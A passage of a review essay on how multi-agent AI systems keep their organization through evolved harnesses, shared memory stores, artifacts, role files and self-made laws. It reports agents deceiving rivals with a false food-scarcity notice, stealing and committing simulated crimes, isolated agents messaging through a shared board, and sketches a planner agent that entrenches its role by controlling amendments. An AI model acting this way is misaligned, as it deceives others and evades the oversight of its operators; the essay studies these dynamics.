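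Evolving a harness on one set of tasks can make it perform worse on others. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that a harness evolved with an earlier method scored 69.0 per cent on DeepSWE, while the simpler harness it started from scored 73.2 per cent.

A harness could also affect which model people choose. Suppose an old model scores 60 per cent in a harness fitted to it, and a new model scores 55 per cent in the same harness but would reach 70 per cent if the harness evolved further. A company that tried the new model only in the old harness would keep the old model. The harness would then preserve the arrangement that produced it, much as the valley in Doulcier and colleagues' landscape kept cells on the lower peak.

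The *StarHarness* results are some evidence that a harness can change which model scores highest, but not that it favours the model it evolved with. On ITBench, one of its three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 led the smaller GPT-5.4-mini by 17.7 points in the starting harness. In the evolved harness, GPT-5.4-mini led by 0.7 points, and GPT-5.4, the model the harness had evolved with, came third. On the other two benchmarks, the models kept their order.

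A shared harness combines what several agents have found, so replacing it can hurt performance. In EvolveNet's data-science test, repeatedly adopting the best single client's version left the final score 9 points below that of the combined harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) studies what happens as a system receives more tools or agents, and finds a loss it calls "harness-induced forgetting".

The rule for accepting edits may hinder reorganization more than the harness does. For example, replacing one agent with a planner and two workers might solve 12 new tasks but fail 4 that were previously solved. DarwinX would reject this change if it tolerated fewer than 4 such failures, despite the net gain of 8. Self-Harness would reject it if the number of solved tasks fell in either of its two task sets. Both can still reorganize in ways that cause few new failures, and some edits in Self-Harness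 did divide work among subordinate agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more permissive because it keeps weaker agents as possible parents. In its SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule requiring every new agent to score at least as well as its parent would have ended that line at round 4.

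## Shared memory and lasting artifacts among AI agents

AI agents can also influence one another without editing a harness, by leaving text or code where other agents will find it. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so whatever an agent learns during a task is lost afterwards unless it is recorded outside the model. Agents can record it in a memory store, a collection of text or data that they write to and later read. When several agents share a memory store, each agent's notes become part of the environment the others work in.

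### How a shared store works

*G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory store for teams of agents with three linked layers. The bottom layer holds the agents' full conversation from each past task. The middle layer lists the tasks, links related ones, and records whether the team succeeded at each. The top layer holds general lessons, each linked to the tasks that support it.

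Suppose a user asks a team to heat an egg in a simulated kitchen. The system then goes through five steps:

1. It finds the past tasks with the most similar descriptions, such as heating a potato, and adds the tasks linked to them.
2. It collects the lessons that those tasks support, for example that the microwave door has to be open first.
3. A language model picks the most relevant past tasks and cuts their conversations down to the essential exchanges.
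4. Each agent receives the lessons and excerpts that suit its role, so a planner starts with different memories from the agent that carries out the plan.
5. After the task, the system stores the new conversation, adds the task and its outcome to the list, and draws new lessons.

The cuts in steps 3 and 4 limit what the agents read, but the full conversation stays in the store and can influence the team again when a similar task comes up.

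Zhang and colleagues added the store to three existing multi-agent systems. The largest gains they report are 20.89 per cent in success on tasks in simulated environments and 10.12 per cent in accuracy on factual questions. The retrieved guidance can include how an earlier team divided its work, so a store like this could help preserve a team's organization. The scores measure only performance, so they don't show whether it does.

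The work itself can also serve as shared memory. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes Genesis, a system in which short-lived coding agents work on a lasting software project, such as a compiler that takes several days to build. Later agents inherit the code, much as later termites inherit a mound.

A record may last without changing which habits a group of agents keeps. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which a group of AI agents works together. The agents write exhaustive records, including guides for newcomers, but they don't direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. They can now search the group's history, but it still has little influence on what they do.

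### Artifacts that outlast their makers

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, compares its agents' artifacts with niche construction. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid and need food to survive. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An agent begins with 50 units of energy and lives for at most 100 steps. It can send messages, give energy to other agents, steal energy from them, or spend energy to produce an offspring, which inherits its parent's personality settings with random changes.

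An agent can also create an artifact, a named piece of text that stays on the grid for as long as its maker specifies. Other agents that reach it can read, edit, take or destroy it. Because runs could last 3,000 steps, many artifacts outlasted their makers.

Agents wrote lists of food locations, assigned tasks and drew up rules for sharing energy. In one run, agents wrote orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and declarations of independence in response. Agents could also use artifacts to benefit themselves to the group's detriment. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south; according to its recorded reasoning, the aim was to keep rivals away.

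The researchers tried eight versions of this world, with five runs of each. A run ended early if the population died out.

| Version | Change from the main version | Average length in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Unreadable artifacts | Agents cannot perceive or use artifacts after making them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
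| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Populations survived longest when no agent could read the artifacts, which counts against the idea that artifacts helped these populations survive. The researchers suggest that agents with less text to process coped better. Agents told to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction and soon died out.

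Artifacts may have mattered more to how the agents organized themselves. The researchers identified communities from a network of interactions and used two Claude models to label behaviour in the agents' logs. When artifacts were unreadable, the labels showed less division of labour and less collective memory than in any other version, and the population split into more communities, 16.6 on average.

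The way the researchers built the network weakens the evidence for this split. Handing over an artifact adds 5 points to the link between two agents, while a message adds only 0.5, so making artifacts unusable removes a strong kind of link by definition. The network also covers the whole run, and agents born more than 100 steps apart can never meet, so a population that survives longer will tend to look more fragmented. A fairer comparison would leave out artifact exchanges and use the same number of steps from every run. The decline in division of labour is better evidence because the observer judged it from the logs, although it did so within communities drawn from the network.

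An artifact also reached about 41 per cent of agents inside its community, compared with 6 per cent of those outside. If useful artifacts mainly help the maker's own group, as enzymes in a dense biofilm mainly help the cells that made them, groups that write useful artifacts could have an advantage. But this comparison has the same weakness, because exchanging artifacts helps determine which agents count as a community.

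The AI observer also traced which artifacts built on earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 artifacts in the main version and 102 with abundant food, and the researchers conclude that agents with plenty of food seldom built systematically on earlier work. However, the runs with abundant food were only a quarter as long. On average, the longest chain gained a link about every 4 steps with abundant food and every 10 in the main version. The shorter chains may reflect early extinction more than a failure to build on what others had written.

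### A store that decays

Artifacts in *TerraLingua* can last indefinitely without upkeep. Jones and Hauert (2026) made the store in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* decay, so agents could preserve information only by reading it and writing it again.

Each main run had three agents and lasted 100 cycles. Five runs combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and another five used two copies of Kimi and one of Gemini. An agent remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. Its prompts contained the cycle number and instructions to be curious and creative and to continue its work. It had to check the shared store or its inbox to learn what that work was. It could write up to 5,000 characters per cycle.

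Letters and digits became corrupted as an entry aged, while spaces and punctuation survived. The probability of corruption followed an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 10 cycles and a slope of 0.5. If the curve is the standard logistic one, it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (age − 10)))

This gives about 3 per cent at an age of three cycles, 50 per cent at ten and 95 per cent at about sixteen, when the system deleted the entry. Messages decayed in the same way.

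The stores grew to more than 100 entries, of which the agents together read only about eight in a cycle. Jones and Hauert group the ways in which agents managed them into three strategies:

| Strategy | Runs | How agents stored text | Corrupted share of the stored text they read | Share of text never read again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | Kept adding to a few long entries | 38–52% | 2–9% |
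| Writers | 4 | Made new entries named after the cycle | 5–18% | 5–31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Made hundreds of entries with descriptive names | 20% and 41% | 36% and 43% |

The explorers' strategy is less wasteful than it looks, because an entry's name stays intact until the whole entry disappears. The next agent can therefore learn a good deal from a long list of descriptive names, even if it never opens the entries.

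Both combinations of models produced all three strategies, so the choice of models did not determine how a group managed its store. Since the agents forgot everything between cycles, a difference between two runs of the same combination could last only through what earlier agents had left in the store and inboxes. An agent that finds entries named by cycle will probably name its own the same way, passing the habit on to later agents. This is good evidence that the agents' surroundings influenced which writing habits they kept.

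Agents in every run began naming at least some entries after the cycle. Jones and Hauert think they did this because the prompt included the cycle's number.

### Removing the agents or removing the artifacts

Pal, Wang and Buehler's *SwarmWorld* experiment tests what AI agents have built after the agents are removed. Its subtitle calls it a study of "stigmergic technological evolution"; "stigmergic" means that agents coordinate through what others have left behind. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents design structures and write the programs that control them, working in a simulated space with fixed materials and a fixed set of possible actions. A simulator then exposes the structures to disturbances that the agents had not encountered. The simulation determines whether a structure works, so the agents cannot succeed merely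 by describing it well.

A structure that passes the test can work without its builders. Air continued to circulate in the abandoned termite mound, for example. Passing does not show whether the builders depend on the structure to stay organized. Testing that would require removing the artifacts while leaving the agents in place.

*TerraLingua* comes close to testing what happens when an organized group loses its shared artifacts. In one version, the agents cannot read artifacts, but they never had readable ones to lose. They also could not rebuild them, because anything new they wrote was unreadable. The comparison therefore shows how groups develop without shared artifacts, rather than how an organized group responds to losing them.

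Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, also removed the sharing while keeping the agents. They ran four agents at a time and gave two of them one half each of the same problem. In one case, one agent could work out that its half was 34 and the other that its half was 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. The researchers did not tell the agents that others existed, and the prompt presented the memory store as part of each agent's own workspace. Each agent had up to 20 steps, in which it could list the store's entries, read one, write one or submit an answer.

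The team built the experiment twice, the second time with a different researcher who worked from a written description and did not see the original program. With a shared store, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 trials in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. They never did when each had a private store that looked identical to the shared one. The problem guaranteed a result like this, because neither agent had the number it needed to work out the other's half. The experiment confirms that the agents communicated through the store, but it is little evidence about groups that could manage without one.

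The original prompt told agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, the number of trials in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. The agents had looked at the store only once, at the start, when it was empty. As in AI Village, agents did not go back for information that was available to them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through a shared board.

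An agent can read an entry without using it. In one trial, two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name, so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent later read 77, recognized that it was wrong for its problem, and submitted 52. Counting how many agents read an artifact, as *TerraLingua* does, can therefore overstate the artifact's influence.

None of these experiments removes the artifacts from a group that has already organized itself around them and then lets the group rebuild. Such a test would be the closest equivalent to destroying an ant nest and watching what the ants do.

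### Stored skills that spread errors

Agents can also store material that makes their successors perform worse. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that attempted command-line tasks and then wrote down reusable advice, called skills. The agent used the model Hy3 and attempted the same 50 tasks three times each in each of five rounds. In the first version, every skill went into the prompt for later rounds. In the second, a new skill first had to pass several tests, including a trial on 14 separate tasks and a check that it worked well in combination with the other skills.

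| Round | Skills when all were admitted | Success | Skills after testing | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues attribute the decline after round 3 to inheritance. The agent sees its old skills when it writes new ones, so a mistake in one can pass into others. In their example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file led to two more skills in the next round. Both stayed in the store after the researchers deleted the original.

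Deleting the eight skills that Shang and colleagues had identified as sources of harm recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3. Also deleting everything descended from those skills raised the recovery to 6.7 points. Their conclusion that the damage is irreversible is too strong. In the version without tests, the store only grows, so deleting everything added after round 3 should restore the store that scored 62 per cent. If the restored store scored lower, the earlier peak was probably partly luck.

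Luck could plausibly explain the results, because the margins of error are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the shapes of the two curves, one of which rises and falls while the other keeps rising. But each curve comes from a single sequence of five rounds, and the 1.7-point recovery amounts to only two or three more successes in 150 attempts.

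The decline could also have come from the length of the prompt, since 179 skills may distract the model even if every skill is sound. Deleting the same number of harmless skills would show how much of the recovery comes from a shorter prompt.

The agent still ended up no worse off than it started. It solved 46 per cent of the tasks with three handwritten skills and 50 per cent with all 179. On a separate set of 200 simpler tasks, the 179 skills raised success from 57.5 to 65.5 per cent, but the 37 tested skills raised it to 69 per cent. The agent seems to have lost much of its earlier gain by continuing to write skills, so the case is more like bacteria whose acid slows their growth than bacteria whose acid kills them.

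### Selection among entries, habits and agents

Several things in these experiments could be under selection, and the researchers don't always distinguish them. The clearest case is the tested skill library, where selection acts on the skills. Skills vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and those that fail the tests never reach the agent. But the researchers designed the tests, which don't favour agents that write more skills or a group that stays together. Without the tests, the library keeps every skill, so it has variation and inheritance but no selection.

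Entries can also spread without selection. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents that did not know one another but within a day shared names, a way of choosing where to write and a style of phrasing. The study explains almost all of this by proportional copying. For example, an agent that sees a name in 60 per cent of messages uses it about 60 per cent of the time. On average, the name's share stays the same, but it may still take over by chance, which biologists call drift. Selection would require agents to copy some names more often than their share predicts, for instance because groups that used them did better.

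Copying had little effect where the model already had a strong habit, as with capital letters and number formats, which matters for the claim that agents develop a culture. Jones and Hauert follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber in defining culture as ideas that people keep reconstructing. They count a term as a sign of culture if it outlasts both the agent that wrote it (one cycle) and the entry that contained it (about 16 cycles). They report that the groups' writing stayed coherent for longer than an entry lasts.

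Their study therefore measures culture rather than just using the word as a label, but some terms are better evidence of it than others. A character called Elara might reappear because the models tend to use that name, whether or not they have read it. An invented word such as "emergentia" is much less likely to reappear unless an agent has passed it on. Running the same models with an empty store and counting how often each term appears would show how much the models themselves contribute.

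*TerraLingua* measures culture differently, by tracing chains of artifacts and scoring how new and complex they are. It is also the only one of these experiments in which agents reproduce and pass on traits, so it could in principle show selection on agents if it compared the offspring of agents who write a lot with those of agents who write little, in worlds with and without readable artifacts. Its main measures are instead the survival of whole populations, the behaviour of agents and groups, and the artifacts themselves. The paper describes artifacts as shaping "selection pressures", and Jones and Hauert write that decay introduces "evolutionary pressure", but neither phrase refers to a measured difference in reproduction.

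The evidence on the four conditions is mixed. In all of these experiments, the agents build the structure. The structure persists in *TerraLingua* because artifacts can last indefinitely, and in the decaying store because agents keep rewriting it. The best evidence for the third condition comes from the decaying store, where groups using the same models settled into different habits of writing.

The decaying store also comes closest to meeting the fourth condition, because agents picked up from the store the same habits that built it. The other half of the condition, that the group stays together, has less support because the researchers put the same three agents back into the group every cycle, however little they attended to one another. Gemini stayed in the group even though it checked its inbox in only about a quarter of its turns, compared with more than four fifths for Claude and Kimi.

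Researchers could test this more directly by letting several groups develop their own strategies, then emptying some groups' stores, exchanging others between groups, and leaving the rest alone. Agents that remember nothing are well suited to this test, provided that each group's inboxes are treated in the same way as its store. If groups adopted the strategy in whichever store they received, the store would be maintaining that strategy. The emptied stores would probably fill again, because the prompt tells each agent to continue its work. If the old strategy also returned, the models and the prompt would be enough to explain it. If a different one appeared, the group would have kept the ability to build a store but lost its particular way of organizing one.

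## Roles and rules that AI agents set for themselves

A role definition is text that gives an agent its function in a group, such as planning the work or checking it. The software puts this text into the agent's prompt every time the agent runs, which makes it harder to ignore than a note in a shared store, which the agents in AI Village often ignore. Agents that write role definitions for one another can change how their group divides its work.

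Language models tend to follow their prompts, so a role definition biases what an agent does, but the agent can still depart from it. Some systems also enforce the role in software. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tried both methods on teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. In one version, they instructed the planner in its prompt not to give a final answer. In the other, they made the planner fill in a form with no space for one.

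The teams solved mathematics and science problems. When the reviewer approved an answer, an evaluator that knew the solution marked it and gave a hint if it was wrong. The researchers then removed the roles and gave all three agents the same general prompt. The agents largely stopped dividing the work, but their first answers were no less accurate. After a wrong first answer, teams without roles went on to find the correct one more often than teams with roles, in all five combinations of model and subject.

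The reviewer seems to have caused much of this difference by withholding approval, which left its team with fewer hints. In a test of one model on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but made the team submit an answer in every cycle. The team then solved 61.3 per cent of initial failures, up from 19.8 per cent. However, checks by the evaluator were free, which favours teams that submit often. A cautious reviewer could be useful when checks are expensive.

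Giving an agent a professional label may do little by itself. In tests of GPT-4o-mini on data tasks, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that the label brought no gain, but that a role with a procedure could help.

### When one agent writes another's instructions

Many software projects contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start work. Agents can also write these files. Suppose one agent adds the line "Run every test before making a change". The next agent then runs every test before fixing a spelling mistake, although the task doesn't require this.

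Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how such files affected four combinations of coding agent and model. The agents generally followed the instructions, and did more testing and exploring as a result. Files written by AI had no significant effect on the share of tasks solved, but raised the cost by 20 per cent on one set of tasks and 23 per cent on another. Files written by the projects' developers did better than those written by AI, though their 2.4 per cent advantage over having no file could be due to chance.

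A smaller study of three projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no improvement in correctness, though it could not rule out gains of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Later agents can therefore follow a written rule without benefiting from it, so the rule's survival is poor evidence that it is useful.

### Assigned and self-chosen roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of dividing roles among AI agents in more than 20,000 runs on artificial business tasks, such as planning a change to a company's security system. In one, a coordinator assigned every agent a role, and the agents then worked at the same time. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided not to take part. An AI judge scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

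| Model, with 16 agents | Coordinator assigns roles | Agents choose in turn | Tokens per task when agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 37,000 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 | 47,000 |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 | 57,000 |

Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for. Choosing in turn takes 16 calls to the model instead of 17, but it is slow because each agent has to wait for the one before it.

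Agents that choose their roles in turn also see more of one another's work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing. A cleaner test compared fixed roles with free choice in groups of eight. Free choice raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Most of the advantage in the table may therefore come from seeing finished work. When eight agents chose their roles simultaneously, several picked the same one, and the group scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator.

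Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names during the experiment because they invented new roles for each task. Each role disappeared after one task, so it couldn't influence how the group organized the next.

*Tool-RoCo* (2025), a benchmark in which language models control cooperating robots, found that agents organized themselves too poorly to cooperate well, even when they ran on the larger models tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

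### Project Sid

*Project Sid* (2024), by the AI company Altera, was an early experiment with both specialized roles and rules that agents could amend. It placed 30 agents in a village in the video game Minecraft for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village. Every few seconds, each agent set itself a new goal, based partly on what it believed the others were doing. The researchers used a language model to infer roles from these goals.

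The agents became farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and mostly kept to these roles. When the researchers removed the software module that let agents track one another's intentions, the roles became unstable and much more alike. This suggests that agents specialized in response to their neighbours, but nobody had written the roles down for later agents to inherit.

In a second experiment, twenty-five agents began with a law requiring them to pay 20 per cent of their possessions in tax. The researchers added three agents that campaigned for or against taxation. Halfway through, the voters could amend the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new law cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell from 20 to 9 per cent.

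In a control version, the agents heard the same kind of campaign and proposed amendments, but the law stayed the same and their payments didn't change. The written law therefore had an effect beyond that of the campaigning. The experiment was small, with four runs per condition, but it was well designed and provides evidence that agents can change a rule and that the changed rule then affects what they do.

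### Emergence World

Later experiments gave agents more time and wider powers. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days each. Every town started with the same ten characters, the same laws and the same role definitions, including resource strategist, conflict mediator and risk researcher. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

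The role text went into each agent's prompt but did not restrict what the agent could do. The software restricted actions by place, so an agent had to be in the town hall to propose a law. A proposal passed if 70 per cent of the agents, including its author, supported it.

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | New constitutional articles | Share of actions that were assault, theft or arson |
|---|---|---|---|
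| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| All four | 3 | 15 | 0.04–4.2%, depending on the model |

These figures come from one representative run per town, though Akkil and colleagues report similar overall outcomes in repeated runs. The runs used some of the companies' cheaper models, so the table does not rank the companies' best systems.

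The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public claims be testable. Over the whole run, its agents cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour, despite an instruction in the prompt not to approve everything.

Much of this lawmaking echoed text the researchers had supplied. The tax came from Flora, the resource strategist, whose role definition included an instruction to propose taxes and a statement that the economy "should punish inaction". The original constitution already required verifiable proof of any claimed discovery. The number of new articles also doesn't show whether the agents obeyed them.

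The agents sometimes went beyond their roles. In the mixed town, Lovely, whose role was to build community, published a statistical study of the town that cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade, the risk researcher. Both agents ran on Claude. Akkil and colleagues describe this as a self-organized research programme, but every agent's prompt described scientific exploration as the "richest calling" in the town.

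They also conclude that crime in the mixed town depended on an agent's model, not its role. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, which supports a link to the model. But the third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three, so roles or circumstances may also have mattered. Swapping role definitions between agents that run on the same model would help separate these influences.

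The last three agents in the mixed town tried to recruit a fourth. They passed a proposal for a "Metabolic Auditor" called Lux and wrote a welcome letter, but the system never created the agent. If it had, the group would have added a member to fill a role it had defined itself.

### Laws that run as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round to survive. They write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties or expel members. If a majority approves a law, the software runs it in every later round, whether or not the agents are willing to obey it.

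When fish were plentiful, no one starved in any of the 12 rounds in 75 per cent of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5 per cent of runs without it. This gain is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Lawmaking made little difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually hold only 56 fish. The fish left after each harvest doubled, so the agents could take 28 a round without depleting the lake, which was enough for four agents but not for five. Agents often proposed laws that would expel a member, but when the preview named the member, only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, and keeping everyone often doomed the group. In a separate test of one such law, agents voted for it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member to be expelled and 55 per cent of the time when the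 expulsion would come later.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents made with rules imposed on them. In one of their three settings, six agents played a public goods game and could amend their rules every ten turns. Other groups had no rules, or had fixed rules that a search program had found in advance. The researchers scored each group on productivity, survival and harmful behaviour.

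When the game multiplied contributions by 1.5, groups with fixed rules scored 0.47, self-governing groups 0.38 and groups without rules 0.33. When it multiplied them by only 0.75, contributing destroyed value. The fixed rules still required contributions, and those groups came last with 0.48, while self-governing groups, whose rules adapted better, led with 0.54.

Niranjani and colleagues report that no self-governing group proposed punishment in 30 runs, whereas most human players in Gürerk's experiment ended up choosing a group with sanctions. The contrast is not complete, because one of the agents' rules was a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, though compliance was voluntary. All the agents used the same model, and another model might behave differently.

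### A planner that requires planners

A rule can keep a role in place even if the role doesn't help with the task. Suppose a planner, two coders and a tester share an instruction file that the software puts into all their prompts. They attempt 20 tasks a round and would complete 14 with or without a planner, but planning raises the cost by a fifth.

1. In the first round, both coders edit the same piece of code by accident. The planner adds a rule: "All work must pass through a planner, including changes to these instructions."
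2. In the second round, a coder finds a mistake that it could fix in one line. It sends a request to the planner and waits. The team completes 14 tasks, all of them planned.
3. In the third round, the tester looks through the records for lessons. Every successful task had a plan, so it adds a note that planning leads to success. Every failed task had a plan too, but the team has no unplanned tasks to compare.
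4. In the fourth round, the other coder proposes an exception for small repairs. This would change the instructions, so the proposal goes to the planner, which rejects it.
5. In the fifth round, the team's operator copies the file to start a second team. The file requires a planner, so the new team appoints one.

The rule protects the planner's role by removing the evidence that could count against planning, giving the planner control over amendments, and carrying the role into new teams.

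A planner can make a rule much more likely to last by blocking proposals to delete it. Suppose that in each round there is a one-in-ten chance that an agent proposes deleting the rule, however many tasks the agents have completed. If every proposal succeeds, the rule has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of lasting ten rounds. If the planner blocks nine proposals out of ten, the chance of deletion falls to one in a hundred per round, and the rule has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, chance of lasting ten rounds.

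Researchers could test why a real team kept its planner by letting amendments bypass the planner and letting some tasks go ahead without a plan. If the team then dropped the role and did equally well, the rule had been keeping the role in place. If the team did worse and brought the planner back, the role was useful. Selecting teams by an outside benchmark might not remove a useless planner, because a test that counted only completed tasks would score teams the same with or without it. A test that also counted cost would favour teams without the useless planner.

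### How the rules meet the four conditions

In the example, the planner's rule meets all four conditions. A member writes it, copying preserves it, and it changes which proposals survive. It also keeps in place the role that defends it and makes the other agents depend on that role. This is a weak success, because the rule would sustain a wasteful organization as readily as a good one, and the operator could still delete the file.

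The experiments meet fewer conditions. Agents in Emergence World and Rehm's fishery write laws that last, so they meet the first two. Dochkina's agents invent roles but don't keep them, so they fail the second. The best evidence that a rule changes behaviour comes from Project Sid's unamended law, but the agents paid less tax for only ten minutes, which is well short of a lasting change in which habits a group keeps.

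None of these experiments establishes the fourth condition. The fishery experiment comes closest, because its laws can affect which agents remain. But Rehm did not test whether agents living under a law became more likely to write or defend such laws, and expelled agents had no successors to inherit their habits.

### Imitation or feedback

Language models learn from text that describes many companies, armies and governments. An agent that appoints a planner may therefore be imitating a human organization instead of responding to what its own group has built. Project Sid gives some support to this explanation. Agents whose goal was to create a martial society became scouts and strategists, while those meant to create an artistic one became curators and collectors.

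*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that group behaviour described in earlier studies often disappeared or reversed under stricter controls, including keeping agents unaware of the experiment's purpose. It attributes the earlier results to many agents following instructions or repeating biases from training.

However, imitation and feedback can both contribute. Training may explain why the first planner appears, while the planner's rule explains why there is still one in the fifth round. Researchers can't separate these causes by observing the role, so *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected rule and measuring what happens.

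A first control could give some groups an empty instruction file every round, much like the proposed test of emptying memory stores. If planners were more common in groups that kept their files, the inherited text would be part of the reason. But that result could simply mean that agents follow whatever instructions they find, including instructions that do nothing to preserve themselves.

A stricter control would use a role with no human equivalent. Researchers could invent a "tallier" that must divide every task into exactly three parts, and give this role to two sets of groups. In the first set, changes to the instructions would have to go through the tallier, while in the second, any agent could make them. If both sets completed the same number of tasks with the same resources but the tallier role lasted longer in the first, neither imitation nor usefulness could explain the difference,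 and the role would have been preserved by the rule it helped maintain.
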